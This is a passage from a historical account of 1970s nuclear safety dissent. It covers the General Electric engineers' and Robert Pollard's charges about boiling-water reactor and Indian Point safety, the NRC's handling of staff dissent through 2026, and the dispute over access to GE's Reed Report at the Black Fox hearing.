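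Spencer Bush, a member of the advisory committee, had a concern close to the engineers', though he was not promoting a ballot measure. He agreed that a failed sparger was not in itself a severe accident, but he thought it could start a sequence of events that nobody understood as well as they would like. At Fermi 1, a reactor of a different type in Michigan, a blockage had melted fuel before the operators recognised what was happening. Bush also complained that engineers had "modified and modified and modified" the sparger design. At the Millstone plant in Connecticut, three repairs had failed and a fourth was being tested. General Electric's spokesman said that only time would tell, but that the latest version had run for eleven months without cracking.

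The company and the regulator were not independent sources on every point, because the NRC staff's argument that a blockage would stay within one fuel bundle came from a General Electric report. When a senior NRC official asked the company to confirm that it agreed, the engineer who had presented the staff's case said he would be amazed if it didn't.

### What the advisory committee had not heard

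A General Electric manager told the working group that the "exhaustive efforts to discredit the nuclear industry" had failed to produce any new issues. He took this as a sign that licensing was working. The NRC (1976) made a similar argument in a letter to a congressman. It said that it had met the three engineers and concluded that the regulatory process was already giving their concerns adequate consideration.

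The advisory committee's own answer was less tidy. Moeller (1976), in *Response to Questions Regarding ACRS Testimony*, wrote as its chairman that most of the four engineers' issues were familiar, but he listed six that it had not considered, at least in the form in which they raised them:

- the acceleration of the pedestal that supports the reactor in an accident;
- sudden temperature changes in that pedestal's concrete;
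- the chance that firefighting water could start a chain reaction in stored new fuel;
- the need to update training simulators;
- complete standardisation of control rooms to reduce human error;
- recent experiments on the core spray.

The NRC staff had looked at the first four, decided they were not a problem, and had not passed them on. At least one of those decisions looks poor in hindsight, because investigations of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident found serious weaknesses in operator training and control room layout.

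The three General Electric engineers' charge about core spray shows the most about how information moved. If a boiling-water reactor loses coolant, two rings of nozzles spray water onto the fuel from above the core. The engineers said that General Electric had tested the evenness of the spray only in cold air, and they cited European tests suggesting that steam could keep the water from reaching the fuel.

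The company agreed that it had used room-temperature air, with fans to imitate rising steam. But it denied that these were its only tests, saying it had also tested single nozzles in steam and measured cooling in full-scale heated fuel bundles. It thought the European tests the engineers meant were those of a Swedish reactor manufacturer, which had found in 1974 that the cone of water from a nozzle could narrow in steam. Steam condenses on the droplets, more steam flows into the cone to replace it, and the flow drags the droplets inwards. A narrower cone may leave some of the fuel with less water.

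General Electric had learned of this in May 1974 and tested its own nozzles. In steam, some spray cones narrowed considerably and others hardly changed. The company then rebuilt one ring with much narrower cones than it had measured. The smallest flow to any part of the core fell by about 30 per cent, but no part went dry. The company added that in all but its earliest reactors, water rising from below would cool the core even if the spray removed no heat. It had not yet finished analysing the nozzle tests for those early reactors.

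This was a good answer to the claim that the core might melt, but it did not explain why the advisory committee had never heard of the problem. Isbin asked whether the committee's members had not been astute enough to ask. General Electric's Pat Marriott replied that they could not be "astute enough to ask questions about something that they don't know about". He said the company had told the NRC staff but had not considered it a safety problem. Victor Stello of the NRC apologised for not pointing it out to the committee, but said the staff had sent over the records of its meetings with the company. After a check, Moeller reported that the minutes of the relevant meeting, in September 1974, had never arrived.

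The regulator knew about the spray tests for nearly two years before its statutory advisers learned of them from the three engineers' testimony. An intervenor would have been even less likely than the advisers to ask about the tests.

Another former General Electric employee in the room, by then a professor, had written to the NRC about a related problem, in which steam might hold emergency water above the core. He presented it as a subject for research and expected the results to be reassuring. The NRC's research office thought the danger implausible but was already planning experiments of the kind he proposed. He got quick attention without a press conference, but he was also asking for much less than the three engineers were.

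### How a broken pipe loads the suppression pool

Hanauer's 1972 memorandum dealt partly with steam that bypasses the pool in a pressure-suppression containment, while the engineers' charge concerned how violent the process is when steam enters the pool as intended.

In General Electric's Mark I design, a chamber called the drywell surrounds the reactor. Large vents lead from the drywell to the torus, a doughnut-shaped vessel partly filled with water, and end in pipes that open below the water's surface. The torus has to condense the steam from a broken pipe, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission noted that it also has to supply water for emergency cooling. A tear in the torus could therefore release radioactivity and drain the water needed to cool the core.

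Bajaj, Mohan and colleagues, in *Pressure Suppression Pool Hydrodynamic Effects in Containment System of Indian PHWRs*, described the main loads for an Indian reactor that also uses a suppression pool. In a Mark I they come in roughly this order:

1. Steam from the break pushes the gas in the drywell into the vents. The gas drives out the water standing in the ends of the pipes, which shoots down into the pool.
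2. The gas follows and forms large bubbles under the surface. These throw the water above them upwards. The water hits pipes and supports and compresses the gas at the top of the torus, which pushes the whole vessel upwards. Engineers call this pool swell.
3. Steam then arrives and condenses. While the flow is strong, the boundary between steam and water pulses. As it weakens, steam bubbles collapse suddenly and water surges back towards the pipes, over and over. Engineers call this chugging.

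A modest pressure can produce a large force on a vessel this size. One pound per square inch acting on 1,000 square feet exerts 144,000 pounds of force. The designers had allowed for the overall pressure and temperature in the torus, but the NRC's *Item A-6* states that they had not explicitly included these rapid loads.

Relief valves also create loads. They protect the reactor from excess pressure by releasing steam through pipes into the same pool. At the Würgassen plant in West Germany in April 1972, a relief valve stuck open and heated the pool until the steam no longer condensed smoothly. The resulting vibration damaged the suppression chamber.

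In 1973, General Electric began large-scale tests for a newer containment, the Mark III. In 1975 these tests revealed loss-of-coolant loads that the two older designs had not accounted for, according to the NRC's *Mark II Containment Pool Dynamic Loads Long Term Program*. The utilities that owned Mark I plants formed a group and hired General Electric to re-examine them. By July 1975, one of these utilities, Iowa Electric Light and Power Company, was reporting progress to the NRC in its *Mark I Containment Program Status Report*. The group finished a five-volume short-term study in September. According to the NRC, General Electric's internal Reed Report, which the three engineers later brought to public notice, also covered the effect of such loads on its containments.

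The regulator knew about the problem before the resignations. Bridenbaugh had worked on the review of the containments, so he could give first-hand evidence that plants were running while engineers were still working out loads the plants' designers had left out. Whether the plants should keep running in the meantime was a matter of judgement.

General Electric's Robert Sobon did not deny the omission. He told the working group that reactors had other margins, such as conservative building codes and materials that were generally stronger than the handbooks stated. He argued that these margins allowed time to study a new problem without undue risk. Mark I operators had also begun to keep the drywell at a slightly higher pressure than the torus, which pushes some of the water out of the vent pipes, leaving less to expel during an accident.

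Sobon's argument is reasonable, but it is hard to tell whether a general safety margin covers a specific load that nobody has finished calculating. NRC reviewers later said the structural changes were meant to restore the originally intended safety margin, which implies that the plants had been running with less.

### Whether the testimony changed the pace

The three engineers resigned on 2 February, and on 13 February the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered a change to the Vermont Yankee plant's licence. The order most likely came out of work already under way, although the publicity may have made the NRC less willing to wait. On 6 February the plant's owner had sent the NRC an evaluation of how the plant's torus would behave. The advisory committee took up the plant in early March, and its letter of 12 March, in the NRC's files, cites the short-term study of September 1975 as well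 as these papers.

The later work was slow. General Electric measured pool swell in a quarter-scale model of a slice of the torus, and the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, used a complete three-dimensional model at one-twelfth scale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's records show that the slice consistently gave larger upward forces than the complete model, so designs based on its results were conservative. For the Mark II design, the commission also used experiments at the Marviken power station in Sweden, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of California.

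The NRC completed its evaluation, *Mark I Containment Long-Term Program* (1980), more than four years after the hearings, and the utilities then had to show that each plant met it. *Technical Report TR-5310-1*, which covers one plant, divides the changes into those that reduced the loads and those that strengthened the structure. Typical changes included deflectors to shield the vents from rising water, new fittings to spread the steam from relief valves, and extra supports under the torus. The corresponding report on the Mark III appeared only in August 1984.

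Nothing in this timetable suggests that the testimony sped up the engineering. It did more to make both sides explain in public why plants could run before the work was finished. The explanations also showed that officials used some words loosely. In April 1976 the advisory committee told the new chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that it sometimes called an issue "resolved" in an administrative sense before the technical evaluation was complete, according to a letter in the commission's files.

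### MHB Technical Associates

Later in 1976 the three founded MHB Technical Associates, a San Jose consultancy named after their initials. Intervenors had long struggled to find experts, and MHB offered them former managers who understood General Electric's designs and had a good idea of which documents the company would have written. The Reed Report shows why this knowledge was useful. The NRC's chairman had heard about the report only in a casual conversation at San Francisco airport in 1975. After the three discussed it in Congress, other people could ask for it by name, and General Electric (1978) was still resisting a subpoena for it two years later.

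MHB also worked outside licensing hearings. Hubbard and Minor co-wrote UCS's 1977 critique of the Reactor Safety Study, a large government attempt to calculate the chance of serious accidents, with Henry Kendall. A review group appointed by the NRC concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Other scientists had made similar criticisms, so MHB deserves only part of the credit.

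A Swedish government commission hired MHB to assess the risk of an accident at Barsebäck, a boiling-water plant across the strait from Copenhagen, and the firm reported in 1978. Sweden later fitted the plant with a large filter, which entered service in 1985, so that operators could relieve pressure in the containment without releasing most of the radioactivity. The accident at Three Mile Island had by then given the government a stronger reason than MHB's report to install the filter.

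In California, Hubbard advised the governor's office in the dispute over the Diablo Canyon plant. In 1981 the utility had discovered that its engineers had used the wrong diagram when checking whether some of the plant's supports could withstand earthquakes. The governor and local intervenors asked an NRC appeal board to reopen the case to examine the quality of the design work. Hubbard was well suited to advise on this because he had managed quality assurance in part of General Electric's nuclear business. The board agreed in 1983, though such boards seldom reopened cases. After a hearing, it decided in 1984 that the checks the utility had made since discovering the error gave enough assurance, and the plant went into operation.

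Suffolk County, New York, hired the firm to help it oppose the Shoreham plant on Long Island. In September 1983 the licensing board decided most of the technical safety questions in the utility's favour, but left open the reliability of the emergency diesel generators, one of which had broken its crankshaft in a test that August. The engineers helped the county argue about equipment for years. Shoreham never went into commercial operation, chiefly because the county and the state refused to help plan an evacuation, an issue that required no inside knowledge of General Electric.

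Former employees had little trouble qualifying as experts. In 1982 an NRC appeal board applied the federal courts' test, which allows a witness to qualify through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. Years of designing reactor equipment would normally count. A licensing board could still give the testimony little weight if the witness had not studied the plant in question or if the other side had newer data.

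The engineers' knowledge of particular tests could go out of date very quickly after they left. By 25 March 1976, seven weeks after the resignations, General Electric was already answering them with spray measurements from the previous few months. Their knowledge of the designs stayed current for longer because plants took so long to build. Shoreham received its construction permit in 1973, and the hearings on its operating licence were still going on ten years later. MHB's clients could also use discovery to obtain current documents, which the engineers could interpret far better than most outsiders. But by this time the three earned much of their living from opponents and critics of nuclear projects, so a board had as much reason to consider their interests as those of General Electric's witnesses.

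## Robert Pollard and dissent inside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Robert Pollard testified to the Joint Committee alongside the three General Electric engineers, but he had worked for the NRC. While the engineers could describe how one manufacturer's equipment had behaved, Pollard had coordinated the agency's safety reviews of whole plants. He therefore knew which faults the staff had found, what individual reviewers thought of them and why the agency had accepted them.

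### How the staff wrote a safety evaluation

A project manager ran the staff's review of each licence application. Specialists in the technical branches each reviewed part of the plant and sent the utility rounds of questions. In the second round they also stated "positions" on what they expected the utility to do. Each branch wrote up its conclusions as an "input" to the published safety evaluation report, but the inputs themselves stayed in the agency's files. A licensing board could read that the staff found a system acceptable, but it could not tell whether a reviewer had objected or the staff had dropped a position.

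The *Affidavit of Robert D. Pollard* (1980) includes a summary of his career. He taught sailors to run nuclear propulsion plants and supervised reactor controls on the submarine USS Sargo, then took a degree in electrical engineering and joined the AEC in July 1969. For five years he reviewed control, protection and emergency power systems. In September 1974 the AEC made him a project manager, and his plants eventually included Indian Point 3, on the Hudson River north of New York City.

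The staff had published its main evaluation of Indian Point 3 in September 1973, a year before Pollard's promotion. He therefore inherited most of its conclusions and had to ask his colleagues what they were based on.

### A resignation during a television interview

On 13 January 1976 Pollard handed his resignation to his supervisor. A few minutes later Mike Wallace of CBS told William Anders, the NRC's chairman, about it while interviewing him on camera. The NRC (1976) gave this account in a press release a week later.

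CSIT Newsletter's *News, notes, & comment* (1976) reported Pollard's announcement that he could not "in conscience remain silent" about the dangers of the nuclear programme. He called Indian Point "an accident waiting to happen", a phrase that Time repeated in *Weighing the Evidence*. In February he went to work for UCS as a nuclear safety engineer. Like the General Electric engineers, he had arranged to get as much attention as possible. He also wrote down his charges in enough detail for others to check.

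### Containment isolation at Indian Point 3

In *Report on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Safety Review Process*, dated 6 February, Pollard (1976) described several "illustrative" problems at Indian Point, starting with containment isolation, and cited numbered documents from the NRC's files.

Many pipes pass through the wall of a containment, and after an accident radioactive material could escape through any of them. The NRC's General Design Criteria 54 to 57 dealt with closing these pipes. For pipes that connect to the reactor's cooling system or open into the containment's air, the criteria called for two valves, one on each side of the wall, each either locked shut or automatic. A utility could use another arrangement only if it demonstrated that the arrangement was acceptable for a specific class of pipes "on some other defined basis".

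Pollard wrote that many pipes at Indian Point 3 matched none of the four combinations. Consolidated Edison, the utility, had proposed operating rules that let some isolation valves stay open while the plant ran, even though they could not close automatically and an operator would have to close them after an accident. In its 1973 evaluation, the staff concluded that the design met "the intent" of the criteria. But according to Pollard, neither the staff nor the utility had named a class of pipes that deserved an exception or defined another basis for accepting them.

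He asked the staff's containment specialists why they had approved the design. By his account, they knew it did not meet the criteria, but other licensed plants were no different and it was too late to require changes.

The last two answers explain why the staff would have found it awkward to object, but not why the plant was safe, though it may still have been. Automatically closing a pipe can do harm if it carries water that is useful in an accident, and an operator may have plenty of time to act. But the criteria required somebody to make that argument and define its basis. Pollard asked for little more. He wanted the NRC to evaluate the valves at both Indian Point 2 and Indian Point 3 and, if it still found them acceptable, to publish its technical reasons.

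He also objected to how the staff had written its evaluation. The evaluation described the valves that closed automatically and a "double barrier" against leaks. It left out the valves that did not close automatically, the staff's criteria for relying on an operator, and which closed system of pipes counted as one of the two barriers. Pollard argued that licensing boards and the public could not make sound decisions if the staff gave them only the favourable facts.

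This was the kind of plant-specific claim that UCS had lacked at Pilgrim.

### Submerged valves, flywheels and shared tunnels

After a pipe break, much of the escaped coolant and emergency water collects at the bottom of the containment. Engineers had recently discovered that this water could cover many valves and stop them working, including some that operators needed in an accident. Consolidated Edison proposed to raise a few of the valve motors above the water, let the rest flood and write new operating procedures. Pollard asked whether the new platforms would survive an earthquake, whether operators might need one of the submerged valves if an accident took an unexpected course, and what other equipment would be under water.

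Indian Point 2 was already running with the same uncertainty, and as far as Pollard knew, nobody planned to change anything before it stopped to refuel in April. He called this "totally irresponsible". He thought a regulator should let a plant run only when there are sound technical grounds for thinking it safe, but that the NRC was letting plants run until somebody else produced grounds for shutting them down.

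His next concern was the large pumps that circulate the coolant. If a pipe broke, the escaping water could spin a pump like a turbine until its flywheel flew apart, and a heavy fragment might hit the containment.

The section on electrical equipment drew most on Pollard's knowledge of the files. Reactors have duplicate safety systems so that one can fail without causing an accident. The duplicates and their cables need to be kept apart so that a single event, such as a fire, can't disable both. Indian Point 2 had one tunnel for its electric cables and housed its emergency diesel generators together in a sheet-metal building.

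Pollard traced how the staff had dealt with this. In April 1970 the staff briefed a subcommittee of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards on the plant's weaker electrical features. According to an internal record, the members were "appalled". When the electrical branch later wrote its input for a report to the full committee, it listed the same kinds of items as "accepted", "resolved", "approved with some reluctance" or still "unresolved".

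Two staff reports marked "for official use only" suggested to Pollard that the staff had let many items through because so much else in the plant was deficient that fixing a few would achieve little. In other cases, the staff seemed to have judged that improvements would take too much time and money. These are Pollard's interpretations, and he had already decided that the plant was unsafe. But he gave the reference numbers and asked the NRC to publish the staff's reasons, inviting others to check.

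### The replies

According to Time, Consolidated Edison's chairman, Charles Luce, answered that Indian Point had operated for twelve years without harming the public. Most of that record belonged to Unit 1, an older reactor that ran from 1962 to 1974. The NRC was by then refusing to let it restart until the company made safety improvements. Pollard's charges concerned Unit 2, which had started up in 1973, and Unit 3, which had not yet started. Twelve years without a catastrophe is also very little evidence about the risk of an accident that might happen once in several thousand years.

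Anders's commission ordered two senior officials to investigate. Benard Rusche headed the office that had carried out the reviews. Thomas McTiernan, the agency's inspector, was to look at how managers heard and evaluated their staff's views. The press release announcing the investigation also stated that other staff members had already examined and resolved every safety issue Pollard had raised so far. The commission would have done better to investigate before making that claim.

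A special task group then reviewed his technical points. In a letter on 31 March, the NRC told Congressman Benjamin Gilman that the group had found each point adequately considered and that the points were "not new". Their not being new did not rebut Pollard, who had claimed that the staff knew about the problems and had accepted them for bad reasons. The letter enclosed the inspector's summary report, but its text did not address Pollard's charge that managers disregarded individual reviewers.

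New York's State Energy Office independently checked Pollard's points. Its staff read the documents and the design criteria, and talked to the utility, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the utilities' research institute. In a January 1977 letter, now in the NRC's files, the office agreed that the NRC had adequately evaluated Pollard's points before he resigned and that the safety margins were adequate, with two exceptions.

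The first exception was tornadoes. The NRC had calculated that the most severe tornado considered in reactor design would strike the site about once in 50 million years. But several buildings at Unit 2, including the control room and the diesel building, had no specific tornado protection. A weaker and more likely storm might also wreck them, and nobody had calculated how likely that was.

The second was containment isolation. Two auxiliary steam pipes at each unit had only one isolation valve each, and they did not seem to meet the criteria even as the NRC interpreted them for other pipes. The state office asked the NRC to look at these pipes again.

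The office's findings mostly went against Pollard on the engineering. They are the best outside evidence on his report because the office had no licensing decision of its own to defend. But the office also found a gap in the subject he had chosen to discuss first. The NRC's task group had concluded ten months earlier that this subject had been adequately considered.

### Pollard as a witness and a guide to the files

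By 1980 Pollard was giving a different kind of evidence. His July affidavit concerned hydrogen, the subject of the only contention that the Union of Concerned Scientists had got admitted to the Pilgrim hearing. The NRC kept its 1 per cent limit on how much of the fuel cladding may react, and also required equipment to handle the hydrogen produced if up to 5 per cent reacted. By Pollard's figures, between 30 and 50 per cent reacted in the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, and the hydrogen exploded.

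The explosion raised the pressure in the containment building to about 30 pounds per square inch, less than the building could withstand. Pollard pointed out that some other containments had a design pressure of only 12 to 15 pounds. He suggested replacing the air inside them with nitrogen, so that hydrogen could not explode, or requiring equipment that could handle the hydrogen produced if all the cladding reacted.

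The NRC planned to research hydrogen until September 1982 and to issue a final rule at least two years after an interim one, but it meant to license new plants in the meantime. In June 1980 it had also told licensing boards not to hear contentions that its list of new safety requirements was too short, though companies applying for licences could still argue that a requirement on the list was unnecessary. Pollard called this unreasonable, and it is hard to see a good argument for letting only one side challenge the list.

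Pollard was giving an expert's interpretation of published rules and a well-known accident. It did not depend on anything he had learned at the NRC, and another qualified engineer could have given it. In December 1981 the NRC did require nitrogen in General Electric's Mark I and Mark II containments, though surely more because of the accident than because of any affidavit.

His inside knowledge was more useful in the continuing dispute over Indian Point. In February 1980 he told the commissioners about discrepancies in the staff's safety evaluations, and in March UCS received a request to identify any others. The law firm representing UCS, Sheldon, Harmon & Weiss (1980), replied that UCS could not do this completely, because the staff's inputs were not public. It told the staff where to look instead:

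- compare each branch's input with the published evaluation and explain the changes;
- compare the positions in the second round of questions with the evaluation, and explain any that the staff had not enforced;
- compare what the staff told the Joint Committee in 1976, when rebutting Pollard, with what it now required, starting with fire protection.

Few people who had never worked on a safety evaluation would have known to ask for these comparisons. Pollard, unlike the intervenors at Zion, knew what existed. But UCS still had no right to see the inputs, so it had to leave the comparisons to the people it was criticising.

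Staff members also answered separate questions about his allegations, asked that February. According to the summary in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's catalogue, they replied that the staff had already dealt with the isolation valves and that Pollard's own input was "substantially same" as the final evaluation. If so, nobody had rewritten his part. The summary doesn't show what happened to other reviewers' inputs, or whether the evaluation should have mentioned the valves that lacked automatic closure.

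In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned cables and disabled much of the emergency cooling. The fire was the main reason the NRC adopted a rule in November 1980 that made older plants separate or shield the cables of duplicate safety systems. The rule also applied to the weakness Pollard had described at Indian Point. The NRC later held a special hearing on Indian Point Units 2 and 3 and in 1985 let them continue to run.

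### Ronald Fluegge and Demetrios Basdekas

The actions of other NRC engineers later in 1976 are probably the best guide to whether Pollard was right about the treatment of dissent. That autumn Ronald Fluegge, a 28-year-old staff engineer, resigned too. Fifth Estate's *Nuclear Plants* (1976), an article in a radical Detroit newspaper, quoted his interview with the New York Times. He said the NRC's safety evaluations were "carefully censored to conceal major safety problems" and that the agency was withholding its staff's technical analyses from the public. Nine other staff engineers charged that the agency had refused to consider and act on many serious safety questions from the staff.

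Fifth Estate was not a neutral source, and its article does not discuss the engineering. But the nine make it difficult to dismiss Pollard as a lone disgruntled employee. The NRC answered the staff's charges in a study of about 300 pages, and a Senate committee held a hearing on 13 December.

One of the witnesses was Demetrios Basdekas, who reviewed instruments and controls at the NRC and did not resign. Six years later he wrote a memorandum to the commissioners, *Pressurized Thermal Shock in Commercial Pressurized Water Reactors* (Basdekas, 1982), which includes a chronology of his long argument with the agency.

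A reactor's control systems keep water levels, pressure and power steady in normal operation, and its safety systems take over if something goes wrong. The NRC staff did not review the control systems thoroughly because it assumed the safety systems would cope with any control system malfunction. In November and December 1976, Basdekas objected that a control failure could itself start an accident or make one worse. He proposed that applicants first do a failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers examine a system part by part to work out how each part could fail and what would follow.

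The staff replied that nobody had analysed such sequences but that it believed their consequences would be acceptable. In April 1978 the NRC's research office added that better controls would probably reduce risk only a little. Basdekas later compared these statements with what the industry and the agency did after Three Mile Island. Within a month of the accident, Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's designer, had promised a failure mode and effects analysis of its control system. In May 1979 NRC staff recommended the same kind of analysis for all classes of operating plants.

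Basdekas chose the extracts for this comparison himself. The comparison does not prove that the analysis would have prevented the accident, which also involved a stuck valve and operators who misread what was happening. Still, within two months of the accident, the staff recommended what it had dismissed in 1976, when it admitted that it had no analysis to support its confidence.

In February 1980 Basdekas raised a more specific danger. Years of neutron bombardment make the steel of a reactor vessel brittle, and it may crack if a control failure cools the vessel very quickly while the pressure inside is high. Engineers call this pressurised thermal shock. Basdekas wrote to Thomas Murley, a senior NRC official, who set up a task force the next day. The licensing office then debated the matter for about a year. Basdekas thought the issue would have faded without persistent questions from Representative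 Morris Udall, to whom he was also writing.

By 1982 he wanted the most vulnerable plants to put dummy fuel at the edges of their cores, which would shield the vessel but reduce their power by 5 to 10 per cent. The NRC adopted a rule on pressurised thermal shock in 1985.

By staying at the NRC, Basdekas kept his knowledge current and got a meeting with the chairman and an invitation to brief all the commissioners. Pollard, who had left, had to ask for documents through a lawyer. But from June 1981 to April 1982, Basdekas repeatedly tried and failed to get design information on the control systems of the Oconee plant in South Carolina and other plants. He found that the licensing staff had never asked for it.

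His dissent may also have hurt his career. In December 1976, the month he testified, he moved to the research office, where he worked on advanced reactors until 1981. He did not call this a punishment. But according to his April 1981 performance appraisal, he had failed to establish good rapport with the licensing office's control specialists because of his "aggressive action" in filing differing opinions.

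### The procedure for differing professional opinions

By 1980 the NRC's manual had a chapter on "differing professional opinions". Basdekas had filed one under a formal procedure, and in November 1980 the agency sent it to licensing boards as a notification. In 1974 Judge McGowan had held that an agency need not publish its dissidents' minority report, but now a reviewer's dissent could reach a licensing board without a resignation or a leak.

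Under the NRC's directive (2015), a differing professional opinion can dispute an established staff view, a management decision or an agency practice on technical, legal or policy grounds. The directive promises that employees and contractors can raise such views without fear of reprisal. A small panel of staff who were not involved in the decision reviews the opinion, a senior manager rules on it, and the employee can appeal.

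This procedure covers only decisions the agency has already made. For documents still in preparation, employees can use a second procedure, called non-concurrence, to formally decline to agree to a draft and give their reasons. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects staff to try informal discussion first, and its open door policy also lets them take a concern directly to a manager.

Non-concurrence comes close to what Pollard wanted in 1976. For example, in a paper proposing changes to reactor inspections, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff told the commissioners that they had considered a non-concurrence about how inspectors decide whether a finding is more than minor, so the commissioners knew about the disagreement when they received the proposal. The staff's 1973 evaluation of Indian Point 3 did not disclose any such disagreement.

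The procedures have not satisfied everyone. In 2016 seven NRC engineers thought the agency was too slow to deal with a fault that could leave a plant's safety equipment without adequate power, so they petitioned it through a process open to any member of the public. David Lochbaum of UCS, who had asked why the public should trust the NRC if its own employees did not, discussed the case on Fairewinds Energy Education's *The NRC's Magnificent Seven*, a podcast by critics of the industry. The seven were a tiny share of the staff, and they felt able to sign their names. But they specialized in the equipment concerned and evidently did not expect the internal routes to be enough.

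Recent changes have mostly aimed at speed. The NRC (2023) introduced a rapid resolution process for differing professional opinions and new time targets for resolving them. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) recommended that the agency keep matching the effort it spends on each dissent to the issue's safety significance. On 6 March 2026 the NRC revised both procedures, which it now runs as one Differing Views Program. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), the aim is to significantly cut the time each dissent takes without weakening safety. The revision followed a law and an executive order intended to make licensing more efficient.

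The NRC has good reason not to spend months on a trivial disagreement, and Nuclear News noted that the great majority of the agency's thousands of yearly decisions never lead to a formal dissent. But somebody has to decide early which disagreements are trivial, and the dissenter and the managers will often disagree about that.

The faster procedure was introduced during a very large revision of the NRC's rules, with 27 rulemakings under way. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) on 18 September, senators gave the agency's chairman fifteen days to justify the changes and asked for all the non-concurrences its staff had filed. The senators could ask for these disagreements by name, whereas in 1980 UCS had needed a former project manager to work out where they might lie.

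## The Reed Report: a company's internal study in a licensing hearing

The three engineers told Congress about General Electric's Reed Report in February 1976, but the public could not read it until July 1987. In the meantime, a licensing board in Oklahoma, the NRC's commissioners and a federal appeals court had to decide who could see it, and nearly everyone who saw it had to keep it confidential.

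### What the study was for

In the autumn of 1974 General Electric's chairman, Reginald Jones, asked Charles Reed, a senior vice-president, to work out how the company's boiling-water reactors could compete better. Reed concentrated on availability, the share of time a plant can run. He told the Joint Committee that one utility's large nuclear plants had recently been available about 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 98.5 per cent for General Electric's turbine generators. He said that raising the reactors' availability to 85 per cent would be extremely valuable to any utility.

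According to General Electric's later account of the study, Reed chaired a task force of nine experienced scientists and engineers. Only two came from the nuclear division, because top management wanted the views of people who did not run the business. The task force met eleven times, for two or three days each. Ten smaller groups studied subjects such as fuel, materials and quality control, and talked to scores of the company's nuclear staff.

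The study, dated 1 July 1975, was officially titled the Nuclear Reactor Study. It had a 21-page summary and a main report of about 140 pages. The ten groups' own reports, which the task force used but did not endorse, added 713 pages. Nobody kept the underlying technical papers together, so later readers could not easily check what the groups had relied on.

According to the NRC's 1987 evaluation of the Reed Report, the study's nuclear systems group traced several problems to the company's marketing strategy, which had committed it to larger and more powerful designs before tests and operating experience had verified them. The newest model, the BWR-6, might have to run at as little as 80 per cent of its intended power during part of each fuel cycle. The company had no identifiable engineering organisation to evaluate whole designs independently at critical points. The electrical systems group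 recommended that the company show more concern for safety in nuclear design.

The Reed Report also stated that it was "not a safety review" and that it had found no reason to believe General Electric's plants were failing to meet safety requirements. This was weak reassurance, because the study had not analysed the safety significance of its findings. It looked for causes of lost output, but a cracked pipe or an unverified calculation can cost a utility money and also reduce a plant's safety margin.

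### The list of 27 issues

Section 206 of the Energy Reorganization Act requires the directors and responsible officers of companies that supply nuclear equipment to report defects that could create a substantial safety hazard. In the summer of 1975 General Electric's safety and licensing staff reviewed the study and identified 27 issues that it might have to report, including forces on the containments, control rods that might bind, and lapses in quality assurance. The staff decided that it did not have to report any of them.

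In March 1978, General Electric told the NRC that each issue in the study was either not reportable or already known to the agency. That October, it gave a licensing board a slightly different account, saying that the agency had known about all 27 issues with safety significance. It also conceded that the list did not necessarily include everything in the study that arguably related to safety, because an issue had to meet a stricter legal test to be reportable. People who later treated "the 27 safety issues" as the study's whole safety content overlooked this concession. The NRC's later documents count 25 issues because they list two of the original items under other headings.

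During the Joint Committee's hearings, two senior NRC staff members spent 23 and 24 February 1976 reading the study at General Electric's Washington offices. They reported that it contained no safety concern unknown to the agency. They acknowledged in their memorandum that they had not traced how the NRC had learned of each problem. They also could not tell whether the breaches of quality assurance procedures mentioned in the study should have been reported, because the study gave no specific examples. A General Electric representative told them that the company's licensing group had looked into these breaches. They did not pursue the matter further, noting that NRC inspectors could see the company's audit reports.

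The two reviewers left without a copy of the study or a list of its issues. The NRC's general counsel had agreed that the agency did not need a copy, partly because any government agency might leak one. The lack of a list caused some embarrassment in December 1977, when Congressman John Dingell asked the NRC for the study's safety issues and the agency had to ask General Electric for them. The company sent a list of 27 issues in March 1978 and a report on their status in May.

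In November 1978 the NRC staff told the commissioners that it had no substantive disagreement with the company's account. By then the staff considered three of the 25 issues resolved. Eight still had no final resolution, but the staff thought that interim measures were good enough to keep licensing plants. The others were mostly limits on how plants could operate or questions for individual licence reviews.

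### The request at Black Fox

The Public Service Company of Oklahoma and two electricity cooperatives wanted to build a pair of General Electric reactors called Black Fox. The intervenors opposing the reactors had hired Hubbard, Minor and Bridenbaugh as consultants. On 19 May 1978 the intervenors asked the licensing board to admit a contention that the utility and the NRC staff had not properly assessed the unresolved safety problems discussed in the Reed Report. They also wanted access to the report's relevant information.

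The board refused on 29 June and called the delay inexcusable. Hubbard had told the Joint Committee about the report in February 1976, and one intervenor had attached his testimony to her petition that April. If the intervenors had raised the subject before 21 July 1976, even in general terms, they could have used discovery and might have been able to inspect the report.

The intervenors had known about the report for more than two years, but they would have had to make a claim about a document they had not read and hope that the board would not reject it as too general. The NRC staff could not have told them much about the report. That summer, Vassallo answered questions about the case from the agency's lawyers in *Reed Report*, writing that the staff had no copy and did not rely on the report for any licensing decision.

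The intervenors tried again at the hearing in October. A General Electric witness was testifying about intergranular stress corrosion cracking, in which steel under tension in hot water cracks along the boundaries between its grains. During cross-examination, the intervenors asked for the parts of the report that concerned contentions the board had already admitted. Because they were no longer seeking a new contention, the June ruling did not directly bar the request.

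The board told the utility to produce the parts of the report on the 27 issues. The utility replied that it had no copy, so the board gave it a few days to reach an agreement with General Electric. On 15 October the lawyers met in Tulsa. General Electric offered to summarize, issue by issue, everything in the report that related to safety, and to say where each issue stood with the NRC. The board could privately compare the summary with the original. The intervenors turned this down because they did not want to rely on the board to check the summary.

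On 17 October the board ordered the utility or General Electric to let the intervenors' lawyers and the three former employees inspect the entire report. It gave five reasons:

- extracting the passages on the 27 issues word for word would be difficult, perhaps impossible;
- a summary would not allow the intervenors to cross-examine fully and intelligently;
- the board should not compare a summary with the original without hearing the intervenors' lawyers;
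- a protective order, which would bind the readers to secrecy, would prevent commercial harm;
- the three engineers were better able to lead the inspection than lawyers who admitted they were not nuclear experts.

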